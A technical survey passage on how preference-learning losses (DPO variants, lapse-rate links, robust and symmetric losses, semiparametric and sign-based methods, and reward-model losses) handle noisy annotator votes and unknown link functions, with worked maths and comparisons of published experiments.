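Annotators sometimes misread a response or click the wrong button, even when one response is obviously better. The logistic link leaves almost no room for such mistakes, since it predicts that a response 10 points ahead loses fewer than 5 votes in 100,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between very short video clips. Its reward model assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error doesn't shrink to zero as the difference in reward grows.

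### A link that never reaches certainty

Write σ(z) for the logistic function. With probability 0.9 the annotator considers the pair and votes according to σ(z). With probability 0.1 the annotator picks at random, which favours each response half the time. The link is therefore

F(z) = 0.9σ(z) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9σ(z).

The lapse rate is the share of votes that are random, here 10%. Half of these votes match what the annotator would have chosen anyway, so a 10% lapse rate has the same effect as reversing 5% of all votes.

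The gradient weight is the slope of log F(z). Since σ(z) has slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), the weight is

w(z) = (1 − σ(z)) × 0.9σ(z)/(0.05 + 0.9σ(z)).

The first factor is the plain logistic weight. The second, by Bayes' rule, is the probability that the annotator considered the pair. At z = −10, the probability of such a vote being cast after consideration is about 0.00004, and the probability of it being cast at random is 0.05, so the vote is almost certainly random. Its weight is 0.0008, compared with almost 1 under the plain logistic loss. The weight peaks at 0.63 near z = −1.5 and falls on both sides. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes another loss whose weight falls in this way, which statisticians call the redescending property.

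Even with the lapse rate, the best z is still infinite for any vote share of 95% or more, because F never exceeds 0.95. For smaller majorities, the link widens the gap slightly because it models some of the dissent as chance. An 80% majority gives a best z of 1.61 instead of 1.39.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Label smoothing changes the loss in nearly the opposite way. Its version for DPO, conservative DPO or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share ε of votes points the wrong way and minimises

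−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

With label smoothing, the gradient weight is σ(−z) − ε. For ε = 0.1, it reaches zero at z = log 9, or about 2.2, and beyond that point the gradient reduces the margin z. Smoothing therefore limits the margin on pairs the model already ranks as the annotator did. It does little to limit the effect of a wrong label when the model strongly favors the other response, since the weight at z = −10 is still 0.90.

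Smoothing also moves the estimate further from the correct value. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response, so the correct z is 2.20, and one vote in ten then flips. The recorded share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the plain logistic loss gives a z of 1.52. Conservative DPO applies the same noise a second time, which lowers z to 1.13.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wanted a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, also assumes a known, uniform flip rate. With ℓ(z) for the logistic loss, it minimises

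[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

When we average this over correct and flipped votes, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and ℓ(z) remains. In the example above, the best z is again 2.20. The same construction works for the hinge and squared losses.

The gradient weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), where the second term adds 0.125 to the weight of every vote at ε = 0.1. Robust DPO therefore gives a wrong vote more weight than DPO does, and relies on the more numerous correct votes to outweigh it. At the same ε, if more than 90% of the recorded votes on a pair agree, the loss falls without limit as z grows. This is a serious weakness when each pair has only one vote, unless the model has to treat similar pairs alike. Correcting for noise also takes more data. In the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate and 25 at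 40%.

They correctly object that the value of the exact likelihood of flipped votes, which has the same form as the lapse-rate link, is a biased estimate of the clean loss. But training depends on where the minimum lies. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the exact likelihood has the same minimiser as the clean loss if the flip probabilities, which may differ from pair to pair, are correct.

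Near the reference policy, cDPO and rDPO both behave like DPO with a different β. In the Taylor expansion used earlier, the ratio c that sets the strength of regularisation is 0.5 for DPO, 0.5/(1 − 2ε) for cDPO and 0.5(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. At ε = 0.3, cDPO starts out like DPO with β multiplied by 2.5, and rDPO like DPO with β multiplied by 0.4. A fair test of either correction would have to retune β for plain DPO as well.

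Flipped votes can act like smoothing, because a little dissent is enough to give the logistic loss a finite best z. Under the squared loss, flipping a share ε of unanimous votes only moves the best z from 1 to 1 − 2ε. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses this difference to explain why IPO should tolerate noise well. It also adds smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO to give it a finite stopping point, and reports that this version had the best average score among the methods compared on an instruction-following test, for three models. The stopping point probably had little to do with that result, because at the paper's β of 0.1 it requires the two responses' average log-probabilities per token to differ by about 29, far more than ordinary text allows.

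### Losses that cancel uniform noise

Some losses need no estimate of the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. With a share ε of flipped votes, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

For some losses, flipping labels scales down the expected loss and adds a constant, so the minimiser does not change. Examples are the sigmoid loss, σ(−z); the ramp loss, max(0, min(1, 1/2 − z/2)); and the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z.

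| Loss | Noise it assumes | Weight at z = −10 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | none | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| Lapse-rate link | 10% random votes | 0.0008 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.00004 |
| cDPO | 10% flipped votes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 10% flipped votes | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid | uniform flips, rate unknown | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
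| Unhinged | uniform flips, rate unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unhinged loss has full weight everywhere, so the cancellation does not depend on ignoring votes that contradict the model.

A symmetric loss discards information about the size of a majority. The same equation applies when ε is the share of people who sincerely prefer the second response, so the loss treats a 60% majority as a unanimous one with 40% of the votes flipped. Minimizing it still identifies the response most people prefer, but the best z under the sigmoid loss is infinite for a 51% majority as well as for a 99% one.

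Nishimori and colleagues also allow different error rates for votes for the first and second response. They argue that this noise is equivalent to a single average error rate because the order of the responses is arbitrary. This works for an annotator who leans towards whichever response comes first, provided the order is random. It is harder to apply to their own example, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. If that annotator always votes for GPT-4, the votes contain no information about quality, and no loss can recover it.

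### Experiments with random flips

With enough votes, uniform flips should do little harm to a ranking. Flipping each vote with probability ε turns an average win rate b into ε + (1 − 2ε)b, which preserves the order if ε < 1/2. The logistic and squared losses both rank by average win rate when annotators compare every pair equally often. Any damage must therefore come from having too few votes, from the model memorising individual votes, or from the smaller score differences that flips produce.

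Experiments flip a known share of votes and test the trained model on clean data or with a separate judge. In the table, cDPO and rDPO use the true flip rate in every experiment. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Flips | Logistic without flips | Logistic | Hinge | Squared | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues: film reviews, GPT-2 Large, mean reward | 40% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | – |
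| Nishimori and colleagues: images of digits, small network, accuracy | 40% | 89.8% | 58.3% | 57.6% | – | – | – | 68.8% |
| Same study: Anthropic's HH dialogues, Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | 40% | 84.5% | 79.6% | – | – | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Same study: UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B, win rate | 40% | 60.3% | 55.5% | – | – | 54.4% | 55.2% | 60.7% |
| Luo and colleagues: UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5 1.5B, win rate | 30% | 50.0% | 34.5% | – | – | 29.9% | 40.0% | – |

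The last row comes from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026). The paper trained each policy on about 20,000 pairs and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of DPO trained on clean votes.

Robust DPO recovered all of the performance lost to corrupted labels on film reviews, about a third in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and none on the two Llama datasets. The film reviews were the easiest case, because only positive sentiment mattered and the experimenters had removed close pairs. Conservative DPO beat DPO in only one of the four language-model rows, by 0.1 points on HH. Smoothing did help in a variant of the film-review experiment with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, where it raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased correction raised it to 0.94.

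The hinge loss did about as well as the logistic loss in both comparisons. The squared loss did worst on film reviews, which doesn't fit the prediction that IPO tolerates noise well.

The sigmoid loss did better than the logistic loss wherever Nishimori and colleagues compared them, but part of its lead did not come from handling flipped labels. On UltraFeedback, it led by 3.0 points with the original votes and by 5.2 points at a 40% flip rate. They used β = 0.1 for every method, and the sigmoid loss has no quadratic term at z = 0, so it began with weaker regularisation than DPO. In the digit experiment, the "clean" votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and so already include upsets. If the reward equals the digit, about 9% of votes on unequal digits favour the smaller one. The test counts only whether the model picks the larger digit, so a loss that ignores upsets has an advantage even before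 any labels are flipped.

Reward models trained with the plain logistic loss behave much as expected from the argument about average win rates. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH votes. Flipping 10% of the votes lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped. The average score difference shrank much faster, halving at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large change in the rewards that later training uses.

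### Flips that depend on the responses

Real annotation mistakes are unlikely to be uniform. An annotator is more likely to misjudge two similar answers, or to reward length without checking the content. Such errors can change the order of average win rates, so collecting more votes doesn't remove them.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with length-dependent flips, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and HH votes. DPO's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.3% with 10% random flips, and to 51.7%, close to guessing, with 10% length-dependent flips. Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy votes, reached 62.1% with 10% length-dependent flips but fell to 49.2% with 20%.

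Xu, Ye and colleagues corrupted the labels by scoring each vote with a randomly initialised model of features such as response length, then reversing every vote that scored above a threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of UltraFeedback votes flipped, accuracy was 65.0% for DPO, 65.7% for cDPO and 64.0% for rDPO. Their own method, which estimates each pair's flip probability from response lengths, reached 78.9%. It succeeded because the flips depended on the kind of features it uses. If annotators sincerely prefer shorter answers, the method could treat that preference as a pattern of errors.

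A large drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model writes much worse text. For a one-billion-parameter model in the same study, flipping 40% of the votes lowered DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68% to 52%, but its win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. But on a version of HH with much clearer differences between responses, the win rate fell from 87% to 27%.

Wu also reversed the 30% of votes on which the responses' scores were furthest apart and, in a separate run, the 30% on which they were closest. The first change reversed the smaller reward model's choice on 23% of pairs. The second reversed it on 40%, nearly as many as the 44% when half of all votes were randomly flipped. This is a problem for the lapse-rate link, which mainly discounts votes that contradict a large score difference. For a close pair at z = 0, it only lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.45.

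Random flipping mainly tests whether a model can combine labels without memorising them. It simulates misclicks reasonably well, but not annotators' shared habits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research in which annotators' ratings vary in structured ways, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent. A loss that tolerates 40% random flips may therefore still fail with a much smaller share of systematic errors.

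### A mistake or a sincere vote?

In the example of the student's email, suppose 90% of people prefer the apology and 10% of votes flip at random. The probability that a vote goes to the blunt reply by mistake is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that it goes there sincerely is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A vote for the blunt reply is therefore equally likely to be a mistake or a sincere preference, even if the model's scores are exactly right. If 99% of people prefer the apology, a vote for the blunt reply is a mistake 92% of the time, and if 60% do, it is a mistake only 14% of the time.

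Luo and colleagues prove that if a vote is as likely to have been flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|z|)), which is 27% at a score difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3. Collecting more votes on the same pair doesn't reveal the flip rate either. If 82% of the votes favor one response, that could come from a 90% majority with 10% flips, an 82% majority with no flips, or unanimous annotators with 18% flips. Separating these cases requires an assumption that connects many pairs, such as a common lapse rate.

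The model's scores may also be wrong. Suppose a model has learned to reward length, and an annotator correctly prefers a short answer where z = −5. The plain logistic loss gives this vote a weight of 0.99, while the lapse-rate link gives it 0.11, so the model learns from this correction about nine times more slowly with the lapse-rate link.

Methods that judge each vote separately face the same problem. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats a vote as correct, flipped or tied according to the model's score difference, while Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each vote a reliability between 0 and 1. In their tests, both won about 54% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean votes, and neither got worse as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%. Yet RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped votes, along with 11–13% of the others, and *PLC-DPO*'s corrections fell on flipped votes no more often than chance.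 Both methods also beat DPO when no votes were flipped. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than finding the flips, perhaps from handling errors already in the dataset or from generally limiting the influence of contradicted votes.

Estimates of the noise in real datasets are just as hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the HH votes as noisy. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the human votes and reversed the 25% of HH votes that contradicted the model's predictions. DPO's win rate rose after the reversal, which *RLTHF* takes as a sign that the procedure fixed more errors than it introduced. The win rate could also have risen because the judge shares the majority's taste and therefore favours a model trained without the minority's votes.

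## Learning when the link function is unknown

Most corrections for annotator mistakes adjust the logistic link. Suppose instead that votes depend on the score difference through an unknown increasing function F that is the same for every pair. The votes still contain a lot of information about which responses are better, but it is much harder to tell by how much.

### Order and spacing

Suppose annotators choose A over B 56% of the time on one prompt, and C over D 94% of the time on another. Under any increasing link, C is further above D than A is above B, but the link's shape determines how much further. The logistic link gives differences of about 0.24 and 2.8, a ratio of more than 11. Other links could give a ratio of 2 or 100. More votes on these two pairs would make the percentages more precise but would not determine the ratio.

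*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if the link is logistic with a known scale, the full set of choice probabilities determines every score up to a shared constant. This result depends on the choices being noisy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if people always choose the better option, their choices reveal only the order of the scores, because there are no mistakes to indicate which scores are close.

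Chains of comparisons can also determine the ratio. As in the triple test described earlier, if the vote share for A over B equals the share for B over C, the two gaps are equal, so the share for A over C gives the value of F at twice that gap. Longer chains with smaller steps recover the rest of F. With only one pair per prompt, however, such chains exist only if the model treats similar responses to different prompts alike.

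### When the spacing matters

The spacing between scores doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the top response, because sampling sixteen answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gives the same result under any increasing transformation of the scores. Under a KL penalty, however, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so the size of every gap between scores affects the result.

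In a simple example, there are two prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The true reward gaps are 1 and 2, and β is 1. The best policy chooses the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. If the better responses receive 56% and 94% of the votes, a developer who applies the logistic link will estimate the gaps as 0.24 and 2.8. With β adjusted to keep the total KL divergence the same, the resulting policy chooses the better response 56% and 93% of the time. It still favours the better response on both prompts, but nearly all its divergence from the reference policy is on the second. Its gain in average reward over the reference policy is 8% smaller than the best policy's.

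The spacing between rewards also matters when outcomes are uncertain. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either −10 or a positive prize with equal probability. Noise-free comparisons of these outcomes rank the prize first, 0 second and −10 last, whatever the size of the prize. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize exceeds 10, so the ranking doesn't determine which action is better.

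Even a correct link may not give the spacing a developer wants. The logistic scale measures how predictable a vote is rather than how much the better response is worth. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With logistic scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. The paper replaces the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reference answer's score, which reduces the factor to 1.01. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, this gave higher win rates for the same KL divergence.

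*InfAlign* (2024) avoids the problem by replacing each score with its rank among the reference policy's responses. A response that scores higher than 80% of them gets 0.8, whatever increasing transformation we apply to the scores. This sets the spacing between scores by convention, so the reward model only has to order the responses correctly.

### From the best policy to a single index

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps DPO's main idea but treats the link function as unknown. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed limit. The solution is the reweighted reference policy from which DPO starts, with β set so that the divergence equals the limit. The theory also covers other divergences.

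As in DPO, the reward difference between two responses is then βh*, where h* is the difference between their log-ratios under the best policy, π*. If the votes follow F, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = F(βh*) = G(h*), with G(u) = F(βu).

Since F is unknown, G is too, and G absorbs β. Econometricians call this a single-index model. The prompt and the two responses affect the vote only through one number, the index h*, and G, which can be any increasing function, turns that number into a probability.

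Kallus then assumes that the language model can represent π*, so some setting of its parameters gives the correct index. Training becomes a search for the policy whose log-ratios best fit the votes under some increasing link. If the assumption fails, the votes still have the single-index form, but no available policy has the right index, and Kallus's guarantees don't apply. More data wouldn't solve the problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound for logistic fitting in which one term stays constant as the data grows if the model can't represent the true score.

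The votes can't determine the scale of h, because doubling h and stretching G to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Instead, the developer sets the scale after training by multiplying h by a constant chosen so that the divergence on a sample of prompts equals the KL budget.

A single constant can't correct uneven spacing, so Kallus also has to rule out a curved relationship between two policies' indices. Suppose an increasing function m converts one index into the other. Both indices add up along a chain of three responses, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through zero. The argument requires at least three possible responses per prompt and a wide enough range of gaps. These requirements apply to the pairs that the sampling process could produce, so a dataset with one pair per prompt can meet them. With a limited number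 of votes, though, the result still depends on how the model generalises across prompts.

### Fitting a policy without a link

One of the three methods Kallus proposes, profiled SPO (PSPO), finds the best increasing link for each candidate policy and compares the resulting likelihoods. To fit the link, it sorts the pairs by h and averages neighbouring votes until the averages never fall as h increases, so the link is a step function. Kallus proves that the fitted policy approaches the best one as votes accumulate, but gives no rate of convergence.

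*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* alternates between fitting the scores and fitting a staircase-shaped link function. With a staircase link, fitting the scores is no longer a convex problem, so the procedure may stop at a suboptimal solution. The model still improved predictions and rankings on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results.

Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates the link more smoothly, by averaging the votes on pairs with similar values of h. Kallus designs the fit so that small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. Because the curve may rise or fall with h, the method can't distinguish a policy from one that ranks responses in reverse and favours the worst ones. The developer therefore has to check afterwards whether h correlates positively with the votes.

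Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link by comparing recorded votes two at a time. It takes their winner-minus-loser differences, z₁ and z₂, and counts a success if z₁ + z₂ is positive. Ordinary accuracy depends only on the sign of each difference, but RSPO also uses the sizes, so a wrongly ordered vote at −1 gives a success when paired with one at +2 but not with one at +0.5. Kallus proves that, under any symmetric link, the policy with the most successes has the correct index up to scale. Because counting successes gives no usable gradient, in practice Kallus minimises log(1 + exp(−z₁ − z₂)), a version of DPO applied to pairs of votes. The theorem doesn't cover this loss.

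With n votes, the error bounds for OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly as 1/√n for simple classes of policies, but they can shrink much more slowly for flexible classes. In one of Kallus's examples, OSPO's bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's as n^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many votes for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO.

### Training on votes from a different link

To test these methods, Kallus generated votes from

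F(u) = ½σ(4(u − k)) + ½σ(4(u + k)).

At k = 0, this is a logistic link. As k grows, it becomes nearly flat around zero, as if annotators could barely see small differences. The shares of 56% and 94% in the two-prompt example come from this link at k = 1.5. The table shows what happens when a developer converts its vote shares into score differences with the logistic link.

| True reward gap | Vote share at k = 1.5 | Gap inferred with the logistic link |
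|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 56.0% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 75.0% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.7 |

Gaps below 1 shrink almost to zero in the last column, while larger gaps grow. The error is therefore more than a wrong unit, which would have kept the last column proportional to the first. The ranking is still correct because DPO's loss recovers the right order from any increasing link when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

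In the synthetic experiment, Kallus trained small networks on 1,000 votes to choose among ten actions, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All the methods earned a high reward at k = 0. As k rose to 1.5, DPO's reward at a fixed KL divergence fell. The pairs-of-pairs loss also declined, though somewhat less for small k. PSPO earned less but stayed nearly level. OSPO did best throughout, even at k = 0, where DPO's link was correct, so its advantage can't come entirely from handling the wrong link.

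A second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a reward model in place of the annotators. The pattern was similar, though OSPO and PSPO were noisy and the pairs-of-pairs loss was the most stable alternative to DPO. The evidence is weak because each run made only 25 parameter updates on about 400 pairs, and Kallus repeated the experiment only four times and evaluated it on 64 prompts. After so little training, z was probably still near zero, where smooth losses behave alike, so it isn't clear why the link should have mattered.

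The link at k = 1.5 is also far from logistic. If votes follow the probit link and a developer applies the logistic one, the developer overestimates the gap behind a 99% majority, relative to the gap behind a 60% majority, by only 23%. If votes follow the linear link, the developer overestimates it by a factor of 2.3. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine the general problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They find that small, adversarially chosen errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the modelling error.

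### Using only the majority's choice

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, discard the sizes of score differences altogether. Their method is for reinforcement learning in general, where annotators compare trajectories, such as recordings of a simulated robot. Let θ be the policy's parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random direction v and make a perturbed copy of the policy with parameters θ + bv, where b is small.
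2. Run both policies to produce N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch, and collect a vote on each pair.
3. If the majority prefers the perturbed copy, change θ to θ + av, where a is the step size. Otherwise change it to θ − av.

For small b, the difference in average return between the two policies is about b times the dot product of v with the gradient of the average return. The average return therefore increases along v if the perturbed copy is better and along −v if it is worse. Averaged over many random directions, the steps follow the gradient. The method only requires F to be increasing, smooth and symmetric, so that the better batch gets more than half the votes.

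The method requires a large number of votes. In the convergence proof, a majority of N votes becomes reliable once the expected vote share is about √(2/N) away from one half. Under a logistic link, this is a score difference of 0.58 with 100 votes and 0.06 with 10,000. A larger b makes the two policies easier to tell apart but weakens the relationship between their difference and the gradient.

With T rounds, d parameters, trajectories of H steps and a well-chosen b, Zhang and Ying bound the expected length of the gradient, up to constants and logarithms, by

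√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √E).

A small gradient means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, but a better policy may still exist. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many votes per round. The factor √d is about 77 for the networks in the robot tests, which have about 6,000 parameters, and about 32,000 for a language model with a billion parameters.

E is the difference in average return below which votes may favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 1. A second policy earns 2 with probability e, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. The second policy is better, since its average return is 1 + e. But if annotators always choose the better of two trajectories, it wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8e, which is below one half until e exceeds 0.375. When e is below 0.375, collecting more votes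 makes a majority for the worse policy more likely. Larger batches help, since E shrinks roughly as 1/√D, but each annotator would then have to judge the average quality of many trajectories. As with the safe and risky actions, we can't tell which policy is better on average just from knowing which outcome is better.

In the robot tests, 101 simulated annotators voted on one pair of trajectories per round. The table gives the average return after 1,000 rounds. DPO, the reward model and ZPG all assumed a logistic link. ZPG is an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that uses the link to estimate the size of each difference. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the majority prefers.

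| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic votes | HalfCheetah, linear votes | Hopper, logistic votes | Hopper, linear votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost less than 50 points when the votes became linear, while ZPG lost 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the wrong link, which distorts the length of each step but not its direction. The wrong link can't fully explain the differences between columns, because the evolution strategy assumes no link and still lost 415 points on Hopper. The linear votes were also less informative about close contests. Near a tie on HalfCheetah, an extra point of return raised the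 chance of winning by 0.0005 with linear votes and by 0.00075 with logistic votes.

In a separate test on a small grid with random disturbances, ZPG with the wrong link reached about the same final return as Sign-SZPO, but more slowly. When ZPG had the right link, discarding the sizes lowered Sign-SZPO's return to about 8% below ZPG's on HalfCheetah and made almost no difference on Hopper.

### The costs of an open link

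Methods that estimate the link need more votes and are also harder to train. A staircase link is flat between its steps, so it gives almost no gradient there. In the language-model experiment, Kallus had to smooth the staircase and mix in 5% of a logistic link for both PSPO and OSPO. In the synthetic experiment, both methods began with a short period of ordinary DPO. A developer who chooses not to assume a particular link for theoretical reasons may therefore still depend on the logistic loss to get training started.

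Assuming a single F for every prompt and annotator may be a more serious problem. If votes on difficult prompts are noisier, a large gap on a difficult prompt can produce the same vote share as a small gap on an easy one, so vote shares no longer rank the gaps correctly. Kallus considers the case where we know only that the better response wins more than half the time. The votes then identify the sign of each gap, but for flexible models they generally can't determine its relative size. A policy that matches all the signs is optimal for some reward that ranks each pair correctly, though perhaps not for the true reward.

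A model with a learned link still assigns one score to each response. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error in DPO when votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model: the available policies may be unable to represent the best scores, and score differences may be unable to represent the votes. A more flexible link can reduce the second error when the logistic link has the wrong shape, but not when the preferences form a cycle, because no increasing link can fit one.

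## Experiments with reward models

Reward models offer a cleaner test of a loss than direct alignment methods, because they involve no reference policy and no β. Researchers can fix the data and the base model and change only the penalty on z. Most of them measure the result on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The reward model is correct on a prompt if it scores the better response higher. The overall result is the average of its accuracies on Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

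### Eight losses on the same pairs

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., October 2024) compared eight losses by training the chat model Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 pairs. In the table, p is σ(z), the probability that the logistic link assigns to the recorded vote. The last column averages the three categories other than Chat.

| Loss | Penalty | RewardBench | Chat | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
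| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | −log p | 93.8 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Logistic with temperature T | −log σ(z/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 93.6 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(0, p − ½))^γ log p | 93.4 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − z) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Tempered log, t < 0 | (1 − p^(1−t))/(1 − t) | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Squared | (z − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.0 |
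| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_w) − log(1 − σ(r_l)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 91.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss remains the best overall, but the top five losses are too close to rank. Although they give no error bars, the limited number of test pairs alone puts a standard error of about 0.5 points on each average, and the top five span exactly 0.5. The logistic loss leads the temperature version because of about five of the 358 Chat comparisons, and it comes fourth on the other three categories. The tempered-log and squared losses trail by 0.9 and 1.5 points, which is probably more than the choice of test pairs can explain, though a different random seed or margin might. Only the cross-entropy result is clearly worse.

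Changes to the data had effects at least as large as changes to the loss. When Liu and colleagues removed pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark and retrained with the logistic loss, the average score rose by 0.5 points. When the same model was trained instead on a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs, the average was 88.1.

Two of the near-ties are expected mathematically. A temperature multiplies the best z by T for every vote share, and the scoring layer can absorb that factor. The focal loss changes which pairs dominate training, but gives almost the same relative spacing as the logistic loss. It reduces the weight of pairs that the model already orders correctly. With γ = 2, its gradient weight falls by a factor of about 950 between z = 0 and z = 3, compared with about 10 for the logistic loss. But solving the balance equation gives a best z very close to the log-odds divided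 by 2.7, for shares up to 99%. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trains its reward models with a focal version of the logistic loss.

The tempered log has the gradient weight p^(1−t)(1 − p), which vanishes on pairs the model gets badly wrong. At t = 0 it would be the sigmoid loss from the experiments on flipped labels. The tempered log did well on Chat but scored only 87.4 on Chat Hard, against 91.4 for the logistic loss. Chat Hard includes adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks attractive. If the model initially prefers the worse response, the tempered log corrects it only weakly, although such errors need a strong correction.

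Cross-entropy trains the reward model to score every preferred response above zero and every rejected one below zero, so it isn't a function of z. On prompts whose responses are all good or all poor, it has the same difficulty as the single-response losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. It beat every other loss only in the safety category, where refusing to help with a harmful request is right whatever the alternative.

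The dataset also made it hard for different links to produce different results. In almost three-quarters of the pairs, language models wrote the answers and another reward model scored them. The highest-scoring of five answers became the winner and the lowest-scoring became the loser. Because these labels follow a single score without noise, they contain none of the upsets (wins by the lower-scoring answer) that distinguish one link from another.

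### Margins, smoothing and the size of an update

Two common variants of the logistic loss have had inconsistent results. One subtracts from z a margin set by how much better the preferred response is, and the other uses label smoothing. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, tested both on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with 80,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, report results for the same model with 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from the same collection. The table shows the average RewardBench scores.

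| Training pairs | Logistic | With margin | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 61.1 |
| 80,000 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The margin helped with the smallest and largest datasets but hurt with the middle one, while smoothing helped only with the largest. The plain logistic loss also did better with 80,000 pairs than with 400,000. Xie and colleagues had searched extensively for the best learning rate for each baseline, which may explain these results. If so, tuning the learning rate helps more than either variant.

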